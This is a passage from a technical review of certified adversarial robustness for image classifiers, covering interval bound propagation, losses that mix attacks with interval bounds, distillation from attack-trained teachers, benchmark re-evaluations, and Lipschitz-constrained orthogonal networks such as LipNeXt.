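Accuracy also depends on the network's depth and width. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers and found that accuracy on the training set peaked at seven layers. Widening the network kept helping, but by less and less. One reason is that narrow layers inflate intervals even when they lose no information about individual points. If high-dimensional data pass through a random 50-dimensional subspace and back, IBP multiplies the radius by about 32, and even the smallest box that contains the result has about 5.6 times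 the original radius. The paper reports that extra width improved certified accuracy in all its main comparisons, but its table shows that doubling the width lowered IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 from 34.17% to 33.98%.

### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training*, by Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, compared five bounds on the same convolutional network for MNIST. They first scored each bound by how much it could certify on an ordinarily trained network over a range of budgets. They then trained a new network on each bound and certified it with the same bound at epsilon = 0.3.

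| Bound | Score on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox bound uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact linear expressions everywhere else. It is provably tighter than IBP, so it certifies every prediction that IBP certifies. The best network for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best network for IBP. But training on hBox gave a worse network than training on IBP, so the problem must be how gradient descent searches for the weights.

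One explanation is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Take a neuron max(0, x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 1 for any weight w between −1 and 1, and IBP returns this exact value. CROWN switches its lower line for the ReLU from slope 0 to slope 1 at w = 0, so its lower bound drops there from 1 to 0, then rises with slope 1 as w increases. At w = 0.05, a gradient step to raise the bound would increase w, although decreasing w to just below 0 would raise the bound to 1. hBox has similar jumps wherever a ReLU becomes stable.

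The Wong and Kolter bound has no jumps, but it has a different problem, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. The IBP bounds change piecewise linearly as the first layer's weights shift along a line. But the slopes in the Wong and Kolter bound, u/(u − l), depend on the weights, and this dependence compounds with each layer, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. Their degree can reach 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such a function can have a great many local optima.

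Comparing existing bounds cannot separate these effects, because the bounds differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a more controlled experiment. They widened the intervals in IBP before each ReLU, either by a fixed amount or by an amount that jumped as the bounds changed but never exceeded the fixed one. At one setting, the fixed version reached 80.0% certified accuracy. The version with few jumps, which is tighter, reached 81.8%, but the version with very many jumps reached only 57.0%. Tightness therefore helps training, but enough discontinuity outweighs the benefit. They also tried to repair the tighter bounds one property at a time, but each repair tended to damage another property, and no repaired bound beat IBP.

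*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths the loss instead of altering the bound. It replaces the loss at given weights with its average over Gaussian noise added to those weights. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the slope of the CROWN bound at w = 0.05 from +1 to about −2.8, so a gradient step now moves w back towards the better side of the jump. However, estimating the average requires evaluating the bound repeatedly, and the bound is already slow to compute.

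Smoothing has not replaced interval bounds. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) still judged interval bound propagation the most effective bound for training, and Kaulen and colleagues reached the same view in 2026.

### What intervals can and cannot certify

IBP can give very different intervals for two networks that compute the same function. One example is the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0. A network can compute it as 1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1), and for x in [0, 2] IBP then gives the range [−1, 2]. If the network instead computes it as max(0, 1 − max(0, x)), IBP gives the exact range, [0, 1]. This raises the question of whether every useful function has a network that IBP can bound tightly.

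*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that any continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are arbitrarily close to the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) shows that two hidden layers are enough. Neither paper shows how to find such a network by training.

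Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a limit on IBP using three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network must give the outer two a negative score and the middle one a positive score. No ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1.

At radius 1 the regions around the points touch, so a continuous network that is correct at every smaller radius must output 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network gives the same output at two points, some interval strictly between them has an IBP range that includes that output. Some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore has an IBP range that includes 0, so IBP cannot prove that the score stays positive there.

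A small network shows how both theorems can hold:

f(x) = 1 − 100 max(0, x − 0.99) − 100 max(0, −x − 0.99)

At radius 0.99, IBP certifies all three points. Around the middle point, both ReLUs are inactive and the score is exactly 1, while around the outer points it never exceeds −1. At radius 0.995, the true minimum around the middle point is 0.5, but IBP returns 0 because it subtracts the largest values of both terms at once. We can replace 0.99 with any radius r below 1 if we also replace 100 with 1/(1 − r). Every radius below 1 therefore has a certifiable network, but no single network works for all of them. The approximation theorem allows a small error, but any error is too large near a boundary where the score must fall to zero.

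A stricter limit applies to networks with only one hidden layer, even when the regions are far apart. For points spaced two units apart on a line with alternating labels, Mirman and colleagues prove that no such network lets IBP certify 2/α + 5 or more of them at radius α (rounding 2/α up). At radius 0.5, that rules out certifying nine points. Each change of direction in the function requires another ReLU, and many of these are still active at the far end of the line. Their slopes cancel in the true function but add up in the interval. One hidden layer is enough to classify any number of such points robustly if no interval proof is required.

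A benchmark fixes one perturbation budget. If images of different classes are even slightly more than twice that budget apart, the approximation theorem guarantees a network that IBP can certify on all of them. The network might have to be enormous, and it might do badly on new images, but no limit on interval arithmetic rules it out. Mirman and colleagues therefore claim too much when they present the three-point theorem as an explanation for the large gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on benchmarks.

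## Losses that combine attacks with interval bounds

For ReLU networks under l-infinity changes, the highest certified accuracies come from training on a value between the loss at attacked inputs and the loss computed from interval bounds. Networks trained only on attacks are hard to certify, and those trained only on interval bounds misclassify many unaltered images. The combined loss allows wider intervals than IBP training does. After training, a complete verifier checks robustness where these intervals are too wide to prove it.

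The combined loss is not sound because it can be lower than the true worst-case loss. A low value therefore does not prove that the network is robust, even on the training inputs. The certificates are still sound because the verifier checks the finished network, regardless of how it was trained.

### Attacks and boxes inside the network

In 2020, Balunović and Vechev introduced COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training). As De Palma describes it, COLT runs the attack inside the network rather than at the input. It computes a convex region that contains every output a hidden layer can produce for the permitted inputs. The attack then searches that region for a point with a high loss, and COLT trains the later layers on that point. The resulting loss can be higher than the true worst case, because the region may contain points that no permitted input produces, or lower, because the attack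 may miss the worst point in the region.

IBP-R (2022) matched COLT at small perturbation budgets. It trains on ordinary attacked inputs and adds a penalty on the areas of the ReLU triangles. A ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1 has a triangle of area 0.5, and narrowing that range to −0.1 to 0.1 cuts the area to 0.005.

TAPS (2023) passes intervals through the first part of the network and runs PGD on the rest. Mao and colleagues explain in CTBENCH that the two errors partly cancel, because the intervals overestimate the worst case and PGD underestimates it. TAPS also passes the gradient from the attack back through the intervals, so the attack helps train the early layers too. It runs a separate attack for every class, so training the second part of the network on CIFAR-10 takes about ten times as long as with a single attack.

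SABR, also from 2023, uses intervals throughout the network but starts from a much smaller box. An attack finds a harmful input, and IBP then bounds the loss over a small box around it. If that input is too near the edge of the perturbation set, SABR moves the box inwards until it fits.

The two-neuron network from the previous section has a margin of 0.1 for every input, but for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, IBP gives the range [−0.1, 0.3] and so cannot certify the prediction. If the attack stops at 0.6 and the small box has a tenth of the full width, the box runs from 0.58 to 0.60 and IBP gives the range [0.08, 0.12]. Training then no longer penalises the network for a negative margin that comes only from the interval arithmetic.

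The disadvantage is that the bound covers only the small box, so a harmful input elsewhere in the perturbation set has no effect on the loss. For CIFAR-10, De Palma sets the box's width to 1% of the full width at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255. Even at 70% in each of the 3,072 coordinates, the box fills only about 10^(−476) of the perturbation set's volume.

STAPS combines the two methods from 2023 by starting TAPS from one of SABR's small boxes.

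### Mixing the two losses

A simpler approach is to compute both losses and take a weighted combination, with a weight α between 0 and 1. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced three such losses in 2024. MTL-IBP averages the losses themselves:

MTL-IBP = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

CC-IBP averages the margins and then computes the loss from the result:

CC-IBP = L[ (1 − α) × margin at the attacked input + α × interval bound on the margin ]

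Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses:

Exp-IBP = (attack loss)^(1 − α) × (interval loss)^α

Suppose that a two-class network has a margin of 2 at the attacked input, a true worst-case margin of −0.5, and an interval bound of −4. The attack has missed a change that causes misclassification. With the cross-entropy formula ln(1 + e^(−m)), the attack loss is 0.127, the true worst-case loss is 0.974, and the interval loss is 4.018. The combined losses are:

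| Loss | α = 0.01 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 0.166 | 2.073 |
| CC-IBP | 0.134 | 1.313 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.131 | 0.714 |

At α = 0.01, MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP are all far below the true worst-case loss. At α = 0.5, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP are above it, while Exp-IBP is still below it. Nobody knows the true value during training, so none of these losses can serve as a bound.

Both values of α are realistic, since De Palma uses 0.01 for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even with a weight of 0.01, the interval term dominates the loss while the intervals are very wide. If the interval bound on the margin were −400, the interval loss would be about 400, and MTL-IBP would add 4 to a loss that otherwise comes to about 0.126. The term's influence fades as training narrows the intervals.

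A loss is expressive if raising α from 0 to 1 increases it continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss. All three combinations are expressive. SABR is too, with α as the relative width of the small box, because a box of zero width is the attacked input and a box of full width is the whole perturbation set. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues found that this flexibility was crucial for the best results, since the right balance differs greatly between benchmarks.

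### Certifying the finished network

Certification typically starts with fast methods. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first check that the network classifies the unaltered test image correctly, then run AutoAttack. If the attack fails, they try to prove robustness with plain intervals, then with CROWN's linear relaxation, then with a version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of its lines, and finally with a complete branch-and-bound verifier. Each image has a limit of 1,000 seconds and counts as uncertified if that time runs out.

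Complete verification helps most at small budgets. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, which classified 80.11% of unaltered images correctly, Kaulen and colleagues report that CROWN certified 51.35% of the test images and complete verification certified 63.24%. At 8/255, complete verification raised certified accuracy by less than a point, from 34.64% to 35.44%. Training at the larger budget gives the intervals much more weight, so a stronger verifier certifies few additional images.

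If α is too low, the network's robustness can't be proved for many inputs. Melis and colleagues trained networks on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, with eight values of α between 0.05 and 0.0005. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

Networks trained only on attacks are more accurate than certified ones, both on unaltered images and under attack. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of this accuracy to certified networks by distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to imitate a trained one (the teacher). Teacher and student have the same architecture, so the purpose is not to make the network smaller.

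De Palma's method, CC-Dist, appeared in February. It compares the features of the two networks, meaning the outputs of their last hidden layers. For each feature, CC-Dist takes the student's value at the attacked input and the student's IBP bounds, then uses α to form a narrower range:

from (1 − α) × attacked value + α × lower bound
to (1 − α) × attacked value + α × upper bound

The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the unaltered image to the farther end of this narrower range. Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value at the attacked input is 0.8, and the student's IBP range is [0, 3]. At α = 0.01, the narrower range is [0.792, 0.822] and the penalty is about 0.04. At α = 0.5, the range is [0.4, 1.9] and the penalty is 0.81. CC-Dist combines the sum of these penalties with the CC-IBP loss.

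AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June, imitates the teacher's output probabilities and leaves the interval bounds out of the imitation. Its loss is

(1 − α) × KL( teacher's probabilities at x, student's probabilities at x_adv ) + α × interval loss

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. The student therefore learns to answer an attacked image as the teacher answers the original.

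A finite margin can minimise the distillation term, whereas cross-entropy on a single correct label keeps falling as the margin grows. For example, if the teacher gives a cat 90% and a dog 10%, the distillation term is lowest when the student's scores for the two classes differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother, but they did not test this explanation separately from the method as a whole.

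Robust teachers seem to be better than ordinary ones. When De Palma replaced the attack-trained teacher with an ordinary network at 2/255, the student's certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% that CC-IBP reached with no teacher. Melis and colleagues saw a smaller drop at 8/255, from 35.85% to 35.37%. On TinyImageNet, De Palma also tried a teacher with a different architecture and higher clean accuracy (50.90%, compared with 47.18% for the usual teacher), but its student had lower clean and certified accuracy. The new teacher had trained for 30 epochs instead of 100, so the experiment does not settle whether larger teachers can help.

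### The published scores

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The first four rows come from CTBENCH, in which Mao and colleagues retrained each method with the same code, and the last two come from the papers that introduced those methods. For TAPS and STAPS, the table uses whichever certified more images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
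|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

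At 2/255, every combined method beats IBP by at least 7 points in certified accuracy and at least 9 points in clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images). At 8/255, the combined methods improve clean accuracy by up to 7 points but barely change certified accuracy. SortNet, whose architecture has a built-in Lipschitz limit, reaches a higher certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255.

Results can vary between training runs, so De Palma trained CC-Dist and CC-IBP six times each. At 2/255, CC-Dist averaged 81.59% clean and 64.43% certified accuracy, compared with 79.83% and 63.51% for CC-IBP, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure. At 8/255, CC-Dist raised average clean accuracy by about one percentage point, but its certified accuracy of 35.05% was well within the uncertainty of CC-IBP's 34.89%. CC-Dist also improved both measures on TinyImageNet and on ImageNet shrunk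 to 64 by 64 pixels.

The evidence that AD-CERT is better than CC-Dist is weaker than it looks. Melis and colleagues compared the two with the same code, teacher and verifier. The largest advantage they report in certified accuracy is 5.40 points, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where AD-CERT reached 65.20% and their version of CC-Dist reached 59.80%. But De Palma had reported 64.60% for CC-Dist on that benchmark, which would leave AD-CERT only 0.6 points ahead. Melis and colleagues used the settings they chose for AD-CERT in both methods, and acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap. Their version of CC-Dist was more accurate than AD-CERT under AutoAttack, at 69.97% against 68.38%, so its low certified accuracy does not show that it was easier to fool.

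The two papers also report opposite results on what a student should imitate. De Palma found that distillation on the networks' output scores gave lower certified accuracy than distillation on features (63.65% against 64.60%). Melis and colleagues found the reverse. Both results could be right, because De Palma's version mixed interval bounds into the student's scores before comparing them with the teacher's, whereas AD-CERT compares probabilities at the attacked input only.

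### Comparing students with their teachers

Melis and colleagues compared each AD-CERT student with its teacher:

| Benchmark | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
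| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The verifier did not certify any teacher on any of the first ten test images within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The teachers are hard to certify, but these timeouts do not show that they are easy to fool. AutoAttack, which searches for inputs that fool a model, failed on 41.99% of the test images for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255.

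Ten images are also too few to establish a rate near zero. At 8/255, only about four in ten images survive AutoAttack, so probably only about four of the ten could have been certified. De Palma tested his own teacher networks on 500 images each and certified 1.2% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% for TinyImageNet. Some attack-trained networks can therefore be certified on a sizable minority of inputs, at least at a small budget. Even at a true rate of 17.4%, ten random images would yield no certificates about 15% of the time.

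The student at 8/255 has a true robust accuracy between 35.84% and 36.69% on the test set. The only useful bound for the teacher is an upper one, 41.99%. The teacher may well be more robust, but nobody has proved it. The student loses almost 20 points of clean accuracy in exchange for its guarantee. The choice between them is much easier on MNIST, where the student loses only 0.58 points of clean accuracy and does slightly better than its teacher under AutoAttack.

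### Which gains survive re-evaluation

Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH because papers on certified training often copied older methods' scores from earlier publications, even when the verifiers and time limits differed. New methods had also been tuned more carefully than the baselines. Some implementations handled batch normalisation incorrectly, for example by updating its statistics more than once before a single training step, so different parts of the loss in effect came from slightly different networks.

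Correcting these problems and tuning every method raised most of the scores, and the older methods often gained the most. At 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 55.99% and MTL-IBP's from 63.24% to 64.41%, so MTL-IBP's lead shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4. At 8/255, its lead fell from 0.47 points to 0.13. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 points to 0.15.

Kaulen and colleagues went further by comparing whole ranges of trade-offs. A method can usually gain clean accuracy by giving up certified accuracy, so a single pair of scores depends partly on which trade-off the researchers preferred. For each method and benchmark, Kaulen's team ran an automated search over 300 training configurations and kept the Pareto front, the networks that no other network in the search beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. They used fast incomplete verification during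 the search and complete verification at the end.

The table compares CTBENCH's scores with one network from each new front, again with clean accuracy first.

| Method | Scores from | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | CTBENCH | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| IBP | New search | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
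| CROWN-IBP | CTBENCH | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| CROWN-IBP | New search | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | CTBENCH | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| SABR | New search | 81.96% / 64.11% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | CTBENCH | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| MTL-IBP | New search | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

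The 2019 method CROWN-IBP gained almost 9 points of clean accuracy and almost 4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in the older methods to the ordinary loss on unaltered images. Gowal and colleagues included this loss in IBP training in 2018, but later work dropped it.

Combined losses still outperform pure interval training at small budgets after the new search. At 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy is 8 to 9 points lower than that of SABR or MTL-IBP, and CROWN-IBP's is more than 3 points lower. On TinyImageNet, the combined losses lead both older methods by more than 6 points.

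Kaulen and colleagues' results do not support most of the claimed differences among the combined methods. They treat gaps of up to 0.5 points as insignificant because that is the largest standard deviation they observed across repeated training runs. At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies 65.08% of images, while the best MTL-IBP network from the search certifies 64.61%. CC-Dist reached 81.55% clean accuracy and 64.60% certified accuracy, and the SABR network in the table comes within half a point on both without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP network certifies about 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, with nearly the same clean accuracy. AD-CERT's published record on that benchmark therefore depended on an under-tuned baseline.

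De Palma's repeated runs are good evidence that distillation from a teacher improves CC-IBP when the other settings stay nearly the same. But the search did not include CC-Dist or AD-CERT, which might also have improved with 300 trials, so it is still unclear whether a teacher improves results beyond what careful tuning achieves.

At 8/255, certified accuracy has improved very little. IBP reaches 35.35% after the new search, and AD-CERT, the best ReLU network in these comparisons, reaches 35.84%. The newer methods mostly offer a different balance between clean and certified accuracy, and IBP networks are among the best when clean accuracy matters more. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend that future work concentrate on large budgets.

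Most of these scores probably overestimate performance on new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using test-set results. De Palma says he did so to keep his comparison with earlier work fair. Kaulen and colleagues also chose settings this way in their main search. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings, the resulting networks did worse on the test set. At 2/255, every new front was strictly worse than the corresponding old one, and at 8/255 almost every one was. Some of the drop may have come from training on fewer images.

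The certificates remain valid, but choosing settings on the test set makes the share of test images with certificates a biased estimate of the share among new images.

### How long the proofs take

Certification can take much longer than training. Training AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 7 hours on part of one data-centre GPU, and certifying the 10,000 test images took about three days. At 8/255, training took about 4 hours and certification about 10 hours. De Palma estimated that certifying CC-Dist on the 50,000 test images of shrunken ImageNet would take about two weeks.

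Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP front at 2/255 and 1,585 hours for SABR. Each front contains about ten networks, so one network takes five to six days. Most of that time goes to a minority of difficult images. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 reduced the totals to 208 and 227 hours, and the same networks still formed most of each front. The shorter limit lowers the certified accuracies but is enough to tell which configurations are better.

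Long verification times also limit how the certificates can be used. A researcher can spend a minute proving a property of a test image, but a system that must respond immediately cannot do this for each new input. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow for real-time use. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should aim for networks that fast verifiers can certify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

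### Using interval bounds to prevent single-step failure

The same losses can help researchers who want empirical robustness but do not need certificates. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tested whether interval bounds could prevent the sudden failure that can occur in single-step training.

De Palma and colleagues first measured the interval loss of networks trained only on attacks. Training with more attack steps gave a lower interval loss. As the budget grew, the interval loss fell for networks trained on five or ten steps of PGD, but rose for networks trained on the single-step method N-FGSM. Earlier work had found that multi-step attacks make a network more nearly linear around each input, and that the failure of single-step training is associated with a loss of this local linearity. A nearly linear network also tends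 to have tighter bounds. They therefore reasoned that reducing the interval loss directly might give single-step training some of the same benefit.

When tuned for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy, Exp-IBP prevented the failure in settings that are standard in research on single-step training. In some of these settings, it matched or beat training on five-step PGD while using only single-step attacks. It did relatively better with shallower networks and longer training, where even pure IBP training gave better empirical robustness than ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets.

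Computing intervals adds training time, which offsets part of the time saved by using a single-step attack. De Palma and colleagues therefore also introduced ForwAbs, a penalty that replaces the interval loss and takes only one extra evaluation of the network. It too can prevent the failure, with much less added computation than Exp-IBP. ForwAbs is not a bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not certify that the network is robust.

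## Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

If we know a network's Lipschitz constant, we can certify a prediction by running the network once, without a verifier. But it is hard to build an accurate network whose constant is both known and small.

### From margin to radius

Suppose a network gives each class a score and has Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm. Let m be the margin between its two highest scores. Moving the input by a distance r then moves the list of scores by at most Lr. To change the prediction, the adversary must make some rival's score catch up with the top one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best use of a movement of length s is to raise the rival by s/√2 and lower the leader by s/√2, which closes a gap of √2 s. Hence

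margin after a change of length r ≥ m − √2 L r

and the prediction cannot change as long as

r < m / (L√2)

With a Lipschitz constant L = 1 and a margin m = 0.6, the certified radius is 0.6/1.414, or about 0.42. The usual l2 budget for these networks is 36/255, or about 0.14, and certifying an input at that radius requires a margin of 0.20.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers the general p-norm case. In the l-infinity norm, each score can change by up to Lr, so the margin m can shrink by 2Lr. The radius is therefore m/(2L), or 0.3 in the example.

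A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a limit on L, since multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

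### Why multiplying layer constants usually fails

The l2 Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. A ReLU has constant 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a sound upper bound for the whole network, but the bound is often too loose to be useful.

Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Ten such pairs also change nothing, yet the product is 4¹⁰, about a million. A margin of 0.6 would certify a radius of only 0.0000004. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

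Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of activations (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*).

Orthogonal matrices avoid the mismatch. A square orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input and preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. A chain of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at any depth. The remaining slack comes mainly from the activations. Many of these networks therefore replace ReLU with MaxMin, which sorts each pair of neuron values with the larger first. MaxMin only reorders values, so it also preserves length.

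### The main constructions

An ordinary gradient step would destroy a weight matrix's orthogonality, so most methods train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one each time the network runs.

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, start from any square matrix B and form A = B − Bᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley transform then gives an orthogonal matrix:

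Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

For example, let B have 0.5 in its upper right corner and 0 in its lower left. Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), whatever the diagonal of B, and Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. The transform cannot produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a rotation of the plane by 180 degrees, so *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) slightly overstates its range in saying that it reaches every orthogonal matrix with determinant +1.

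A convolution is also a linear map, but its full matrix is too large to invert directly. Trockman and Kolter apply a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and make each matrix orthogonal. On CIFAR-10, their network had 75.33% clean accuracy, 59.16% certified accuracy at an l2 budget of 36/255, and 65.13% accuracy under AutoAttack. The steepest slopes they could find averaged 0.74, so the guaranteed limit of 1 was at most about 35% too high.

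The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, is also orthogonal whenever Aᵀ = −A. The skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) method truncates this series and applies the remaining terms to each input, so keeping more terms makes the network slower to run.

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) divide each column of a weight matrix W by a number large enough to keep every singular value at or below 1, without computing an inverse or a series. For column i, that number is the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. For example, if W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), its singular values are 1.62 and 0.62. Dividing its columns by √2 and √3 changes the singular values to 1 and 0.41. The layer meets the Lipschitz limit but shrinks some directions. Rescaling leaves W unchanged if it is already orthogonal, and in practice training brings these layers close to orthogonality.

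*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced GloRo, which keeps ordinary weights and trains the product bound itself. GloRo adds an extra class that means "not certified", whose score is the second-highest score plus √2 Lε. The network certifies an input at radius ε exactly when the extra class does not have the highest score. If the top scores are 1.0 and 0.4 and L = 1, the extra class scores 0.97 at ε = 0.4 and 1.11 at ε = 0.5, so the network certifies the input only at the smaller radius.

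Training with cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, favors weights that keep the product bound small compared with the margins. The steepest slope that a search found near the data was 6% to 35% of the product bound in GloRo networks and essentially 0% in ordinary networks.

### Training for margins

The certified radius depends only on the margin and L, so training can enlarge it without running an attack. Trockman and Kolter used the hinge loss

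max(0, √2 Lε − m)

where m is now the correct class's score minus the best rival's. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the target margin is 0.707, so an image with a margin of 0.6 adds 0.107 to the loss, and an image above the target adds nothing. They trained with ε = 0.5 even though they tested at 0.14, and found that this loss worked better than ordinary cross-entropy.

Training can also subtract √2 Lε from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy. The result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because no permitted change to the input can reduce any margin by more than that amount. Unlike the combined losses in the previous section, this loss remains sound throughout training if L is a true upper bound.

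Later losses allocate the available margin more selectively. EMMA adjusts the required margin for each rival class according to how close that class is. BRONet, a 2025 network that builds its orthogonal layers from reflections, uses a loss that decreases little when an already large margin widens.

### LipNeXt

Converting free parameters into orthogonal matrices takes extra computation in every forward and backward pass, which had kept most Lipschitz networks small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) removed the conversion in *LipNeXt* and trained networks with one and two billion parameters.

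LipNeXt's weight matrices start out orthogonal, and the optimiser moves them along the orthogonal manifold, the set of orthogonal matrices. It first removes the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. It then multiplies the current matrix by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small matrix with Δᵀ = −Δ, which makes exp(Δ) orthogonal. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the weights stay on the manifold.

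Computing a matrix exponential exactly takes too long, but a few terms of its series are enough for the small steps used to train large networks. When the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses only I + Δ + Δ²/2. For a two-by-two rotation at that limit, the shortened series stretches vectors by about two parts in ten million. Ten thousand such steps would stretch them by about 0.2%, so the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch. It also periodically returns to the matrices from several steps earlier and applies half of the combined update, which steadies training. Dropping either safeguard lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

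LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts. In each block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, a quarter of the mixed channels move by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and the inverse matrix undoes the mixing. Pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only rearranges values and preserves length. The block then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% with this design, 62.2% without shifts, and 79.0% when every channel was shifted.

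Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around at the edges. It states that such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The printed proof has a gap, and the theorem is false when the kernel is as wide as the image. For example, on a row of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves all distances.

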